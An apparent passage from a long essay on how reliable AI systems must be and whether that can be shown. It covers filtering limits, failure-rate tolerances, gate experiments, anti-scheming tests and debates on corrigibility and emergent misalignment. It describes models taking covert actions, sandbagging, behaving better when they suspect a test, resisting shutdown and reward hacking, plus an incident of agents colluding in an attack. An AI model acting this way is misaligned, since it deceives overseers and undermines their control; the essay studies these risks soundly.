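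Ball and colleagues have the strongest results on filtering, showing that no efficient filter can detect certain harmful prompts. According to Großmann, they also identify settings in which filtering the model's outputs is computationally intractable. The barrier depends on the filter being outside the model and having less computing power, so that the model can work out what a disguised prompt means but the filter can't.

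A filter could still be almost perfect on ordinary prompts, because the theorem concerns prompts that someone has deliberately disguised. An average-case tolerance is therefore enough for a service whose users are all honest, but not for a public one. Developers can try to close the gap by giving the filter more computing power or letting it inspect the model's internal activity. They can also have it reject anything it can't fully interpret, as the hospital's checker did with software for drug pumps. This would be acceptable for a booking assistant that handles a few kinds of request, but would make a general chatbot much less useful.

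### Advice that an attacker can read

Some requests are harmful only because of who makes them. Conitzer and colleagues model an AI that advises both a defender and an attacker but cannot tell them apart.

In a hypothetical museum, one guard protects two rooms, with a painting worth 3 in the first and a painting worth 1 in the second. A thief enters one room and steals its painting if the guard is watching the other. The guard's best plan is to watch the first room 75% of the time, at random, which keeps the average loss to 0.75 whichever room the thief chooses. The thief's best plan is to enter the first room 25% of the time.

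Anyone can solve a game this small, but in a large one both sides may need help. Conitzer and colleagues prove that for almost all games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, knowing the defender's best plan makes the attacker's much easier to calculate. The attacker only has to solve a set of linear equations. If the attacker can do this and is at least as good at computing as the defender, three conditions can't all hold:

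- The AI gives the defender enough information to find the best plan in every game.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't find the best plan.
- Everyone receives the same advice and can interpret it.

Relaxing the first condition slightly would satisfy the theorem but achieve little, because an AI could withhold its advice in a single difficult game and help the attacker in all the others. Being right about most users doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker can ask the same things a typical defender would.

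The theorem measures harm by what the attacker can calculate, though, not by how much damage follows. A guard who uses the published plan loses at most 0.75 on average, even if the thief has read it. So public advice can be worth giving when the defender is likely to act on it.

The most promising assumption to drop is that the AI can't tell its users apart. Companies already restrict some powerful models to organisations they have vetted. An AI could also ask follow-up questions that a genuine victim would find easier to answer, but a patient attacker might learn to imitate a victim. Even if only the defender gets the advice, it doesn't always help them when the two sides' interests are not completely opposed. In one of the paper's games, the defender's payoff falls from 3 to 2 because the attacker expects a well-informed defender and changes tactics.

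An AI can also publish only part of what it knows. In another of the paper's games, only the defender's choice matters in half of the possible situations, and only the attacker's matters in the other half. Each side wins half the time if the AI reveals nothing. The same is true if it reveals everything, because each side then wins whenever its own choice matters. If the AI reveals the situation only when the defender's choice matters, the defender wins 75% of the time. But finding the best way to disclose information can be computationally hard, even in a restricted class of security games.

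## How rare failures must be, and whether that can be shown

A developer who accepts that an AI system will sometimes fail still has to choose a tolerable failure rate and find out whether the system meets it. For the worst failures, that rate may be so low that no practical amount of testing could confirm the system achieves it, a problem aircraft engineers faced decades ago.

### How much risk people accept

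Safety engineers often set tolerances with a *frequency–severity curve*, also called an F-N curve. It gives the highest acceptable frequency, F, for accidents that kill N people. Yao writes the limit as

F × N^α ≤ k,

where k sets the overall strictness and α, which is at least 1, sets how quickly the limit tightens as accidents get larger. Suppose k permits an accident that kills one person once every 1,000 years.

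| Deaths in the accident | Limit if α = 1 | Limit if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | once in 1,000 years | once in 1,000 years |
| 100 | once in 100,000 years | once in 10 million years |
| 10,000 | once in 10 million years | once in 100 billion years |

When α is 1, accidents of every size are allowed to cause the same average number of deaths per year. An α above 1 reflects a special aversion to large disasters.

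Yao proves that the acceptable error falls to zero as an AI's capability grows without limit, but the proof assumes that the possible damage also grows without limit. If the worst outcome is the death of all 8 billion people now alive, the limit in this example with α at 1 is one extinction in 8 trillion years. That is extraordinarily strict, but it isn't zero. (Someone who also counts the loss of future generations would set it lower.)

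Civil aviation's best-known limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the number came from. Aircraft systems accounted for roughly 10% of accidents, or four in every 10 million hours. To improve on that, the industry aimed for less than one such accident in 10 million hours from all systems together. It then assumed that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and gave each a hundredth of that limit.

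The figure therefore rests on accident statistics and a round guess about the number of dangerous faults. Nobody has a list of the ways a general-purpose AI could cause a catastrophe, but if there were 10,000, the same reasoning would make the limit for each one a hundred times stricter.

One in a billion is also less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. In US regulations, FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) similarly defines a failure as "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a given type.

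Yao claims that high-impact AI needs an error rate of one in a billion or less, and calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second at that rate would fail catastrophically every 11.6 days. But aviation's one-in-a-billion figure is per hour, not per decision, so to match it at that speed, the system could fail on only about 3 decisions in 10 quadrillion.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses the aviation figure only as an analogy. AI alignment lacks the accident records, clearly defined failures and stable conditions that would give such a number a precise meaning. Navaie instead proposes requiring stronger evidence for a safety claim when the possible failures are more severe and harder to reverse. This is more defensible than borrowing a number from aviation, but it gives developers no number to test against.

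### From a rate to a number of failures

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Suppose each of them has one conversation a week.

| Failure rate per conversation | Failures per week | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 million | 62 million |
| 1 in a million | 1,200 | 62,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.2 | 62 |
| 1.6 in 100 billion | 0.02 | 1 |

To average fewer than one failure a year, the service must fail in fewer than about 1.6 in a hundred billion conversations. If people have more than one conversation a week, the rate must be even lower.

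Whether 1,200 failures a week is too many depends on what goes wrong. A user who gets the wrong train time from the chatbot may miss a train, but even one failure that helps someone release a pathogen is too many.

For recoverable failures, the speed of repair matters as much as the failure rate. A billing fault that affects one conversation in a million would overcharge about 170 people a day, but a company that noticed within a day could refund them all and fix the fault. Repair comes too late for an irreversible catastrophe, so the relevant figure is the chance that it ever happens while the system is in use. Großmann is right that rare failures add up over millions of uses, but the total is often tolerable when each failure is small and fixable.

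Developers therefore need at least two tolerances, because a limit of one failure a year would be needlessly strict for wrong train times and far too lax for extinction. Between these extremes, society might accept a looser limit while it gains experience with a system. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, allow for this at the start of a system's life, but they want people to treat it openly as a political decision about acceptable risk instead of stretching the technical evidence beyond what it can prove.

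### Long tasks and many copies

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and it can fail at any of them. If each of n steps fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this to gates, which are programs that check each action an agent proposes, such as sending an email or moving money, and block forbidden ones. Let q be the share of steps at which the agent proposes a forbidden action and β the share of those actions that the gate misses. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one forbidden action gets through in H steps is

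1 − (1 − qβ)^H.

Suppose 5% of an agent's proposals are forbidden and the gate catches 98% of those. Over 200 steps, the chance that at least one forbidden proposal gets through is 18%.

A developer can also start from the acceptable risk for the whole task, δ, and allow a risk of δ/H at each of its H steps. A 1% limit over 200 steps allows a risk of 1 in 20,000 per step. The steps don't have to be independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Assuming independence would loosen this per-step limit by only about 0.5%.

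Ray notes that developers can avoid dividing by H if they calibrate the gate on complete tasks instead of separate steps. They then need a sample of complete tasks like those the agent will carry out.

Independence matters much more when many copies of a model run at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing today, so that one fails on average. If the copies fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail today is about 1 in 9 million. If they fail only when a shared event makes them all fail, the chance that all 1,000 fail today is 1 in 1,000. The average is the same, but under a frequency–severity curve with α above 1, the acceptable rate for the joint failure is much lower.

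METR's August 2026 account of the July attack on Hugging Face describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. They exchanged messages anyway, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Even separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, but the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

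One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on 1 in a million, but they fail together on 1 in 10,000. The same may happen when one AI model checks another's work, because the second is more likely to make a mistake on a question the first got wrong.

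Assuming that failures are independent can change an estimate enormously. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote on an answer once a second, each wrong one time in a million. If they fail independently, the chance that the vote goes wrong within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

Testing can't easily show whether programs fail independently. If each program failed once in 100,000 hours and two of them failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test the system for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure. They might conclude that the programs failed independently, even though joint failures were hundreds of times more common than independence predicts.

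### How long the testing would take

Under the sampling bound, a tester needs about three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. A single unit would have to run for about 340,000 years. Ten thousand units running at once would take 34 years, and the product would be obsolete by then.

Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that engineers cannot use statistical methods to quantify the reliability of life-critical software. The alternatives were to accept a lower reliability requirement or give up on experimental proof, and they found neither appealing. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year, arguing that even if engineers achieved a low enough failure rate, nobody would know until the product had been in use for a very long time.

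Littlewood and Strigini also give a rule for an observer who starts with no opinion about a system. If the system has run for t hours without failing, the observer should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. To justify giving it a 50% chance of running for another billion hours, the observer needs a billion hours without failure or very good reasons for confidence from elsewhere.

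Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures usually appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

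Butler and Finelli extrapolated the same trend for six programs. They estimated that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last bug that had to be fixed before each program met the aviation standard. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the hours a program ran before the repair don't fully count as evidence about the repaired version. Retraining an AI model raises the same difficulty, since it can change behaviour that developers have already tested.

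AI services have one advantage over aircraft, their enormous number of users. At 1.2 billion conversations a week, a chatbot would complete three billion in two and a half weeks. If none went catastrophically wrong, and someone would have noticed any that did, the company could claim a rate below one in a billion per conversation with 95% confidence. To show a rate below one failure a year, it would need about three years without any, and it would probably replace the model before then.

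This evidence comes only after release, when the public has already taken the risk. Before release, a company might run a million test conversations. Even if all of them went well, the failure rate could still be 3 in a million, which would mean 3,600 failures a week.

Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests practical. Once engineers can run billions of tests, their main doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is reliable. Developers who use one AI model to grade another face the same doubts. If the grader spots only half of all failures, developers need twice as many tests, and if it never recognises a particular kind of failure, more tests won't reveal it.

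Testers can show ultra-high reliability much faster for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that it would take about 16 days for a program that receives one input a month, if testers can try each input in a tenth of a second. This could work for an AI that makes one important decision a month only if testers knew almost at once whether each decision was right, which is unlikely for a decision about a company's strategy.

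### What engineers use besides testing

Aircraft makers never showed by testing that their software met the one-in-a-billion standard. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the standard excluded software faults. No available method could estimate such low error rates with enough confidence, so the industry's software guidelines called for good practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini described this as requiring a very low failure rate and then certifying it by another, insufficient method, though some people called that description a caricature.

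Other industries have the same difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

Engineers therefore design systems so that no single part has to be nearly perfect. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) tells aircraft designers to assume that single failures will happen and to make sure the aircraft can still fly and land safely. It adds that designers usually need to combine two or more protective techniques.

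Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. If assessors assume the software fails once in 10,000 demands, adding a separate mechanism that fails once in 1,000 could meet that requirement, provided the two fail independently.

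AI developers can copy this approach by limiting what an agent can do. If a model deletes the wrong files once in 10,000 tasks, a backup it can't reach protects the files without making the model any better. As with the hospital's drug pumps, the method works best where a simple mechanism can block the harm.

Proofs can also replace some testing. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that formal proof is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, so it doesn't protect against errors in that description. As with Guaranteed Safe AI, the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the model of the world is accurate.

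A developer's record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a company has released eight models and all of them met the required standard. An observer who began with no opinion should put the chance that the ninth will meet it at only 90%, by a formula that Littlewood and Strigini give:

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

This assumes that the ninth model resembles the earlier ones. Engineers try to make that true by changing a trusted design only slightly each time, but a new AI model may differ in size and training data and have new abilities.

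Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that they would emphasize confidence more if they rewrote their paper. A reliability claim needs both a failure rate and the probability that the claim is true. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a system fails less than once in a billion uses, but know nothing about its failure rate if they are wrong. They can then guarantee only that the chance of failure on the next use is at most about 1%. Lowering the claimed rate to one in ten billion would make no practical difference until they reduced that 1% doubt.

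They also rejected a common reading of their work, that nobody can show that software has a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. A few lines of code in a reactor's protection system are far easier to assess than an air traffic control network. A large language model is probably closer to the network, but a small program that checks its actions may be closer to the reactor code.

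### What tests of AI models have measured

Measured failure rates for AI agents are far above these levels. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They studied *covert actions*, in which a model secretly breaks a rule, hides relevant information or deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI trained its models to reason about a written set of rules against such behaviour before acting. The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 environments, that differed from the training examples.

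| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

This is a large improvement, but part of it may come from models recognising that they were in a test. Their written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in one, and they took fewer covert actions the more aware they were of being tested.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. If it takes covert actions in 0.4% of all tests, it must take them in 4% of the tests it doesn't recognise, which is ten times the measured rate. Its rate in real use might be closer to 4%.

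The 0.4% isn't directly comparable with the 1.6 in a hundred billion calculated earlier, because the test situations were chosen to give models a reason and an opportunity to act covertly, which most conversations don't. Most covert actions would also do limited harm. The result is good evidence that training can make covert action much rarer, but it can't establish that catastrophic covert action is rare enough.

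Ray's experiments on gates illustrate how little a small sample can certify. Ray gave 23 AI judges the same 132 instructions, 97 of them legitimate tasks and 35 an attacker's goals. Each judge scored the instructions, and Ray used some of the data to choose a cut-off score that would limit the share of attacks missed. When the limit was 5%, the method made every judge block everything.

This was inevitable with so few examples, because the method can't certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1) from n examples of attacks. About half of the 35 attacks were available for choosing each cut-off, and with 18 examples the lowest miss rate it can certify is about 5.3%. To certify the earlier limit of 1 in 20,000 per step, a developer would need about 20,000 examples, all resembling the attacks the gate will have to catch in use.

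With the limit loosened to 10%, a judge based on the Gemma-2-9B model missed only 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks.

Ray then tested two gates on a working agent, with 949 runs for each condition.

| | No gate | Strict gate | Lenient gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Actions the gate blocked | none | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks the agent completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

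The strict gate clearly prevented attacks. Only four succeeded, but with so few successes, the true success rate could be as high as about 1%. The lenient gate's improvement was too small to be statistically convincing.

Ray also found that blocking an action changes what the agent does next. In a separate comparison of 389 paired runs, the strict gate stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five attacks succeeded only when the gate was present. Developers therefore can't tell from records of an ungated agent how safe it will be with a gate, and have to test the agent and gate together.

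### Arvan's argument about behaviour that changes later

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks that no amount of testing can show an AI to be aligned. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece from 2025, he compares two rules that a language model might have learned:

- Tell humans the truth.
- Tell humans the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie to achieve its own goals.

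Until that moment, a model gives the same answers whichever rule it follows. Arvan infers that no research can establish, before it is too late, which rule a model has learned. Testers can't give an AI real power over humanity to see what happens, and a misaligned AI would have a reason to hide its goals. He adds that infinitely many misaligned goals always fit the same test results.

The date has passed, but anyone can substitute a later one. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman used the same device to raise a problem about all reasoning from experience. Every emerald examined so far is green. It is also "grue", which roughly means green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions, yet people sensibly expect emeralds to stay green.

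If evidence were worthless whenever a rival rule also fit it, nobody could trust a bridge, a medicine or a friend. Arvan's own remedy would also fail. He thinks people can adequately align AI only by the means they use with one another, such as policing and social incentives. But the past evidence that incentives work fits the rule "incentives work until next January" equally well.

In this general form, the argument proves too much. Counting the rival rules doesn't help it, just as it didn't help the Persuasion essay, because the rules' plausibility matters more than their number. People have no particular reason to expect emeralds to change colour next year.

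There is some reason to worry about an AI that behaves well only while others can stop it. Training might reward a model for appearing aligned, and hiding misalignment would serve many goals. Experiments by Apollo Research and OpenAI add some evidence, since models behaved better when they classified the situation as a test.

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a model will behave well until it gains real power and then turn on people. Tests that don't give the model real power come out the same whether or not this is true, so after a billion clean tests the probability is still at least 1%. Arvan is right that these tests can't reassure the developer, but they don't show that the model is probably misaligned either.

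Other kinds of evidence might change the probability, because two programs that have behaved identically so far may still differ inside. A payment program can't start stealing on a chosen day if its code never reads a clock and no input reveals the date. Arvan rejects this kind of evidence for language models because researchers can examine only a tiny part of what such a model might do. Nobody can yet read a large model as easily as a payment program, but this is a limit of present methods. An argument that the same behaviour fits two rules can't show that models following those rules would look the same inside.

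Arvan's examples also count against his prediction that misaligned models would probably stay hidden until they could cause harm. He mentions a Microsoft chatbot that threatened a philosophy professor and a Google model that told a user to die. Both misbehaved openly, so their developers could respond. A more capable model might hide its misalignment better, so open failures in weak models are limited evidence about strong ones.

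Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can assure the safety of an open-ended system, but concludes that tests can still make safety claims more reliable and easier to challenge. Medical trials do this for claims about medicines, even though they can't cover every patient or remove all risk. For a model that might behave differently once it has power, developers would also need evidence from its internal workings and firm limits on how much power it gets.

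### Release decisions in 2026

Companies have to decide whether to release models long before anyone can demonstrate a failure rate as low as aviation's. Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September 2026, as "low", which is a category rather than a failure rate. One reader might take "low" to mean a 1% chance of catastrophe and another a one-in-a-million chance, and no test could show both of them whether the rating was right.

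OpenAI, by contrast, held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September 2026. "Reliably" isn't a numerical threshold either, but deciding to hold a model back requires much less precision. Suppose a company tolerates one serious failure in a million tasks. If a model met that standard, the chance of seeing any failure in 1,000 random tests would be less than 0.1%, so a single failure is strong evidence against release. To be 95% confident that the model met the standard, the company would need three million tests without a failure.

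OpenAI has also proposed using *safety cases*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases are established in other safety-critical industries, and they let a developer combine tests with other engineering safeguards. The developer still has to choose the claim that the argument supports, so a safety case doesn't set a safety threshold by itself.

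For example, a hospital might want to show that an AI agent will permanently destroy patient records at most once in 10 million tasks. Tests might show that the agent tries to delete the wrong records at most once in 1,000 tasks. A separate program might stop 99% of those attempts, and backups might restore the records in 99% of the remaining cases. Together these figures give at most one permanent loss in 10 million tasks.

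The calculation works only if the 99% figures still hold in the cases where the earlier safeguards have failed. An agent that could persuade the separate program to allow a deletion might also persuade it to allow access to the backups. In a good safety case, the developer would state that assumption, give evidence for it and, following Littlewood and Strigini, say how confident they are in the whole argument.

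Someone other than the developer should check the argument, but such checks are still uncommon in alignment research. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. Only one person assessed the papers, which adds further uncertainty.

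## Whether a nearly aligned system improves or drifts

A safety case describes one version of a system, but developers keep retraining their models and have begun to use AI models to train others, so one version's errors can affect the next. The first version can be fairly far from its target if this process removes errors faster than it adds them, but it has to be very close if errors grow from version to version.

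### Ten generations of a small error

Let eₙ be the error rate of generation n. In the simplest case, each generation multiplies the error by the same factor r, so

eₙ = rⁿ × e₀.

The table follows a model that starts by misbehaving in 5% of cases.

| Generation | Error if r = 0.8 | Error if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 4% | 6% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 31% |

If people need the tenth generation to have an error of at most 1%, the first can have an error of up to 9.3% when r is 0.8, but only 0.16% when r is 1.2, a limit 58 times stricter.

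The value of r depends on how much the building of a successor magnifies existing errors (g), what share of the error developers detect (d) and what share of the detected error their repairs remove (f):

r = g(1 − df).

With g at 1.5 and f at 80%, r is 0.8 if developers detect 58% of the error and 1.2 if they detect 25%. The break-even point, where r is 1, is about 42% detection.

Each generation may also introduce new errors. If r is 0.8 and every generation adds half a percentage point, the error rate settles at 2.5%. Repeated correction can therefore produce probabilistic alignment without ever reaching exact alignment.

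The factor r can also depend on the size of the error. Suppose r is 0.8 for errors below 10% and 1.2 for errors above 10%. A model that starts with a 9% error steadily improves, while one that starts at 11% steadily gets worse. An end state's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points that lead to it.

### Christiano's argument for a broad basin

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that acceptable outcomes have a broad basin of this kind. He uses "corrigible" in a wide sense. A corrigible AI helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. He claims that a sufficiently corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible over time, by roughly these steps:

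1. The AI acts on its overseer's current preferences, which it knows only approximately.
2. Those preferences include wanting the AI to be honest, to accept correction and to understand the overseer better.
3. Even a rough model of the overseer is enough to predict this, because it takes little insight to see that people object to deception.
4. The AI therefore helps the overseer find its errors, and it tries to build successors that share the overseer's preferences instead of its own mistaken version of them.
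5. The successor starts with a better model of the overseer and repeats the process.

An assistant might wrongly believe that its owner cares more about saving money than saving time. If saving money is the assistant's own final goal, it will build a successor with the same goal, and the mistake will persist. But if its goal is to do what its owner wants, it can infer that she would prefer a successor that understands her better, even without knowing which of its beliefs about her is wrong.

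This adds to the argument that developers can fix each model's faults in the next one, since here the AI helps with the repairs. It would also make the fragility of value less worrying, because nobody would have to get human values right at the start.

The mechanism works best on mistaken beliefs about what people want. A fault in the AI's willingness to accept correction is more serious, because repairing the other faults depends on that willingness. Christiano gives the example of an AI that accepts correction only because it thinks this serves long-term values it shares with its overseer. A slight divergence in those values could turn it into an adversary.

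He also accepts that some small changes to a mind would destroy its corrigibility, and that an AI that has learned to be corrigible may still fail on unfamiliar inputs. He describes his account as "not at all formal".

### Whether competence works against correction

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that corrigibility conflicts with the reasoning that makes an agent good at achieving goals. A robot built to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, as would a system with almost any other goal. On this view, r could rise as systems become more capable, because they would get better at protecting their goals and at hiding that they were doing so.

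Christiano agrees that most agents with fixed goals would have this incentive, but he wants to build a different kind of agent. His AI would switch off because its overseer currently wants it to, and no further goal would outweigh that. This answers the coffee argument if training produces such an agent, but training might instead produce one with its own goals that behaves the same way while it is weak.

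Christiano also reports Yudkowsky's concern that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways once it is more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Yudkowsky therefore wants a principle simple enough for people to formalise and check. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons, rather than be a separate rule it could reconsider. Whether he is right depends on how future systems work internally, and neither man had such a system to examine.

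Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wants to remove the competing goals. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them.

An AI that gives obedience a weight of 90% and profit a weight of 10% would resist a shutdown if resisting lost it one unit of obedience but gained it more than nine units of profit. An AI that runs a large company could easily face such a choice. If obedience were its only goal, no amount of profit would lead it to resist, and it could still run the company because people had asked it to.

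The proposal has a drawback, since an AI that only serves its designated controllers would also serve bad ones. It is also untested. Harms called for collaborators in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, and the accompanying notes say that essentially no empirical work had followed his theoretical framework, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea.

### Gillen's case against the basin

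In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen argues that the basin picture makes the familiar engineering process of testing a system and fixing its faults look safer than it is. He expects this process to remove every fault that testing can reveal and then "run out of fuel" while the most important faults remain.

Gillen compares AI developers to a shipbuilder who can test a ship only on a lake but must promise a customer that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder can find and fix leaks on the lake, but has to calculate the stress of a storm because the lake can't reproduce it. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has helped with ten large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about its own aims. Gillen thinks developers lack the theory to predict what those changes will do.

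He adds that the easiest way to fix a language model is to train it against the bad behaviour someone has noticed. This may remove the cause or only teach the model to pass the test.

In a variant of the recursion, suppose a model has a 5% error, of which tests detect 4 percentage points and miss 1. With each generation, repairs halve the detected part, while the hidden part grows by 20%.

| Generation | Visible error | Hidden error | Total |
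|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Developers would measure an r of 0.5 throughout, but total error would start rising after the third generation and end higher than it began. A falling error rate in tests is therefore weak evidence for a basin unless the tests cover the conditions that matter.

Gillen goes further and considers the iterative approach nearly guaranteed to fail, because he has repeatedly imagined design flaws that would pass every available test and cause trouble later. He acknowledges that this exercise could lead him to overestimate the risk by imagining far-fetched flaws, or to underestimate it by missing real ones. Imagining flaws is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but it doesn't adequately support near-certainty.

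One commenter on his essay replied that the AI and its developers only have to make net progress. In the recursion, this means the product of the generations' factors must shrink. A few bad generations would be tolerable, but only if they were mild. Nine generations at 0.8 followed by one at 10 would leave the error a third larger than at the start.

Another commenter asked why an AI couldn't notice and report a problem with its motives before the problem took hold. Gillen agreed that this might sometimes happen, but expected many such changes to be too fast, because an AI may stop endorsing a habit as soon as it thinks about it. The commenter pointed out that people often lose religious faith in stages, and Gillen agreed that this was a decent analogy. If an AI's motives changed that gradually, developers would have time to intervene.

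Gillen also objects that in Harms's version, the AI and its controllers would design the next version together, and only the controllers' wishes would stop the AI from changing the design as it liked. This would give the AI a strong incentive to let them make certain mistakes. Harms hopes to prevent this by giving the AI a separate preference against manipulating people. Gillen says he has had some success persuading Harms of his wider argument.

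### Training that makes errors spread

Experiments on language models show that a single round of training can turn a narrow fault into a broad one. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models.

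Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as teaching material. Neither produced the effect, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The second comparison is more informative because it suggests that the models responded to what the code implied about its writer, not just to its flaws.

The effect is less common than early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, collecting more than a million responses. Only two of the 12 showed the effect consistently when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. But larger models were more susceptible, which is a bad sign if each generation is larger than the last.

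Stopping training earlier often prevented the problem. When Schreiber and Goldstein used medical data instead of code, early stopping prevented the spread of untruthful behaviour in 67% of cases.

Repairs can also take little training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that further training on a small number of correct answers suppressed the misalignment, even when those answers came from a different subject than the original bad ones. The paper notes that this may not work for other kinds of misalignment.

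It also found that harmless data can cause drift. An internal version of GPT-4o, trained only to be helpful, sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted, and further training on benign human-written data made this worse.

Measurements of the effect are rough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when different judges score the same answers, and that the rate doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. These problems would affect any estimate of r. If one judge found an error rate of 5% and a stricter judge found 6% in the next generation, r would appear to be 1.2 even if the model had not changed.

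In November 2025, Anthropic reported a related effect in reinforcement learning. Models that learned to cheat on their training tasks (*reward hacking*) also began to misbehave in other ways. This setup is closer to ordinary development than training on deliberately flawed code, because a model can discover how to cheat by itself.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the effect in a simple open-source environment and tested several remedies, with four or five separate training runs for each condition. Two of them reduced the misalignment:

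- *Robust environments*, in which the cheats don't work, so that the model isn't rewarded for them.
- *Inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions tell the model that cheating is acceptable. The model may still cheat, but it has less reason to learn that it is the sort of system that breaks rules.

A third remedy failed. The researchers trained models on artificial documents meant to implant a belief that should have had the same protective effect as inoculation prompting. The models behaved as if they held the belief, but reward hacking still made them more misaligned. This supports Gillen's warning that a repair can pass its tests without changing how the model responds to later training. The evidence is limited because the reported error margins reflect variation among test answers, and four or five runs are too few to estimate variation between runs well.

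### AI systems that repair other AI systems

A basin exists only if something corrects errors at least as fast as training creates them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of the correcting.

They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. They could see their scores and one another's results but not the test questions, and they were forbidden to copy answers from a stronger model.

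Success meant closing the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

A model that improved from 60% to 80% would close half the gap to 100%. The agents had to improve the model's scores on several tests at once. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement, and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

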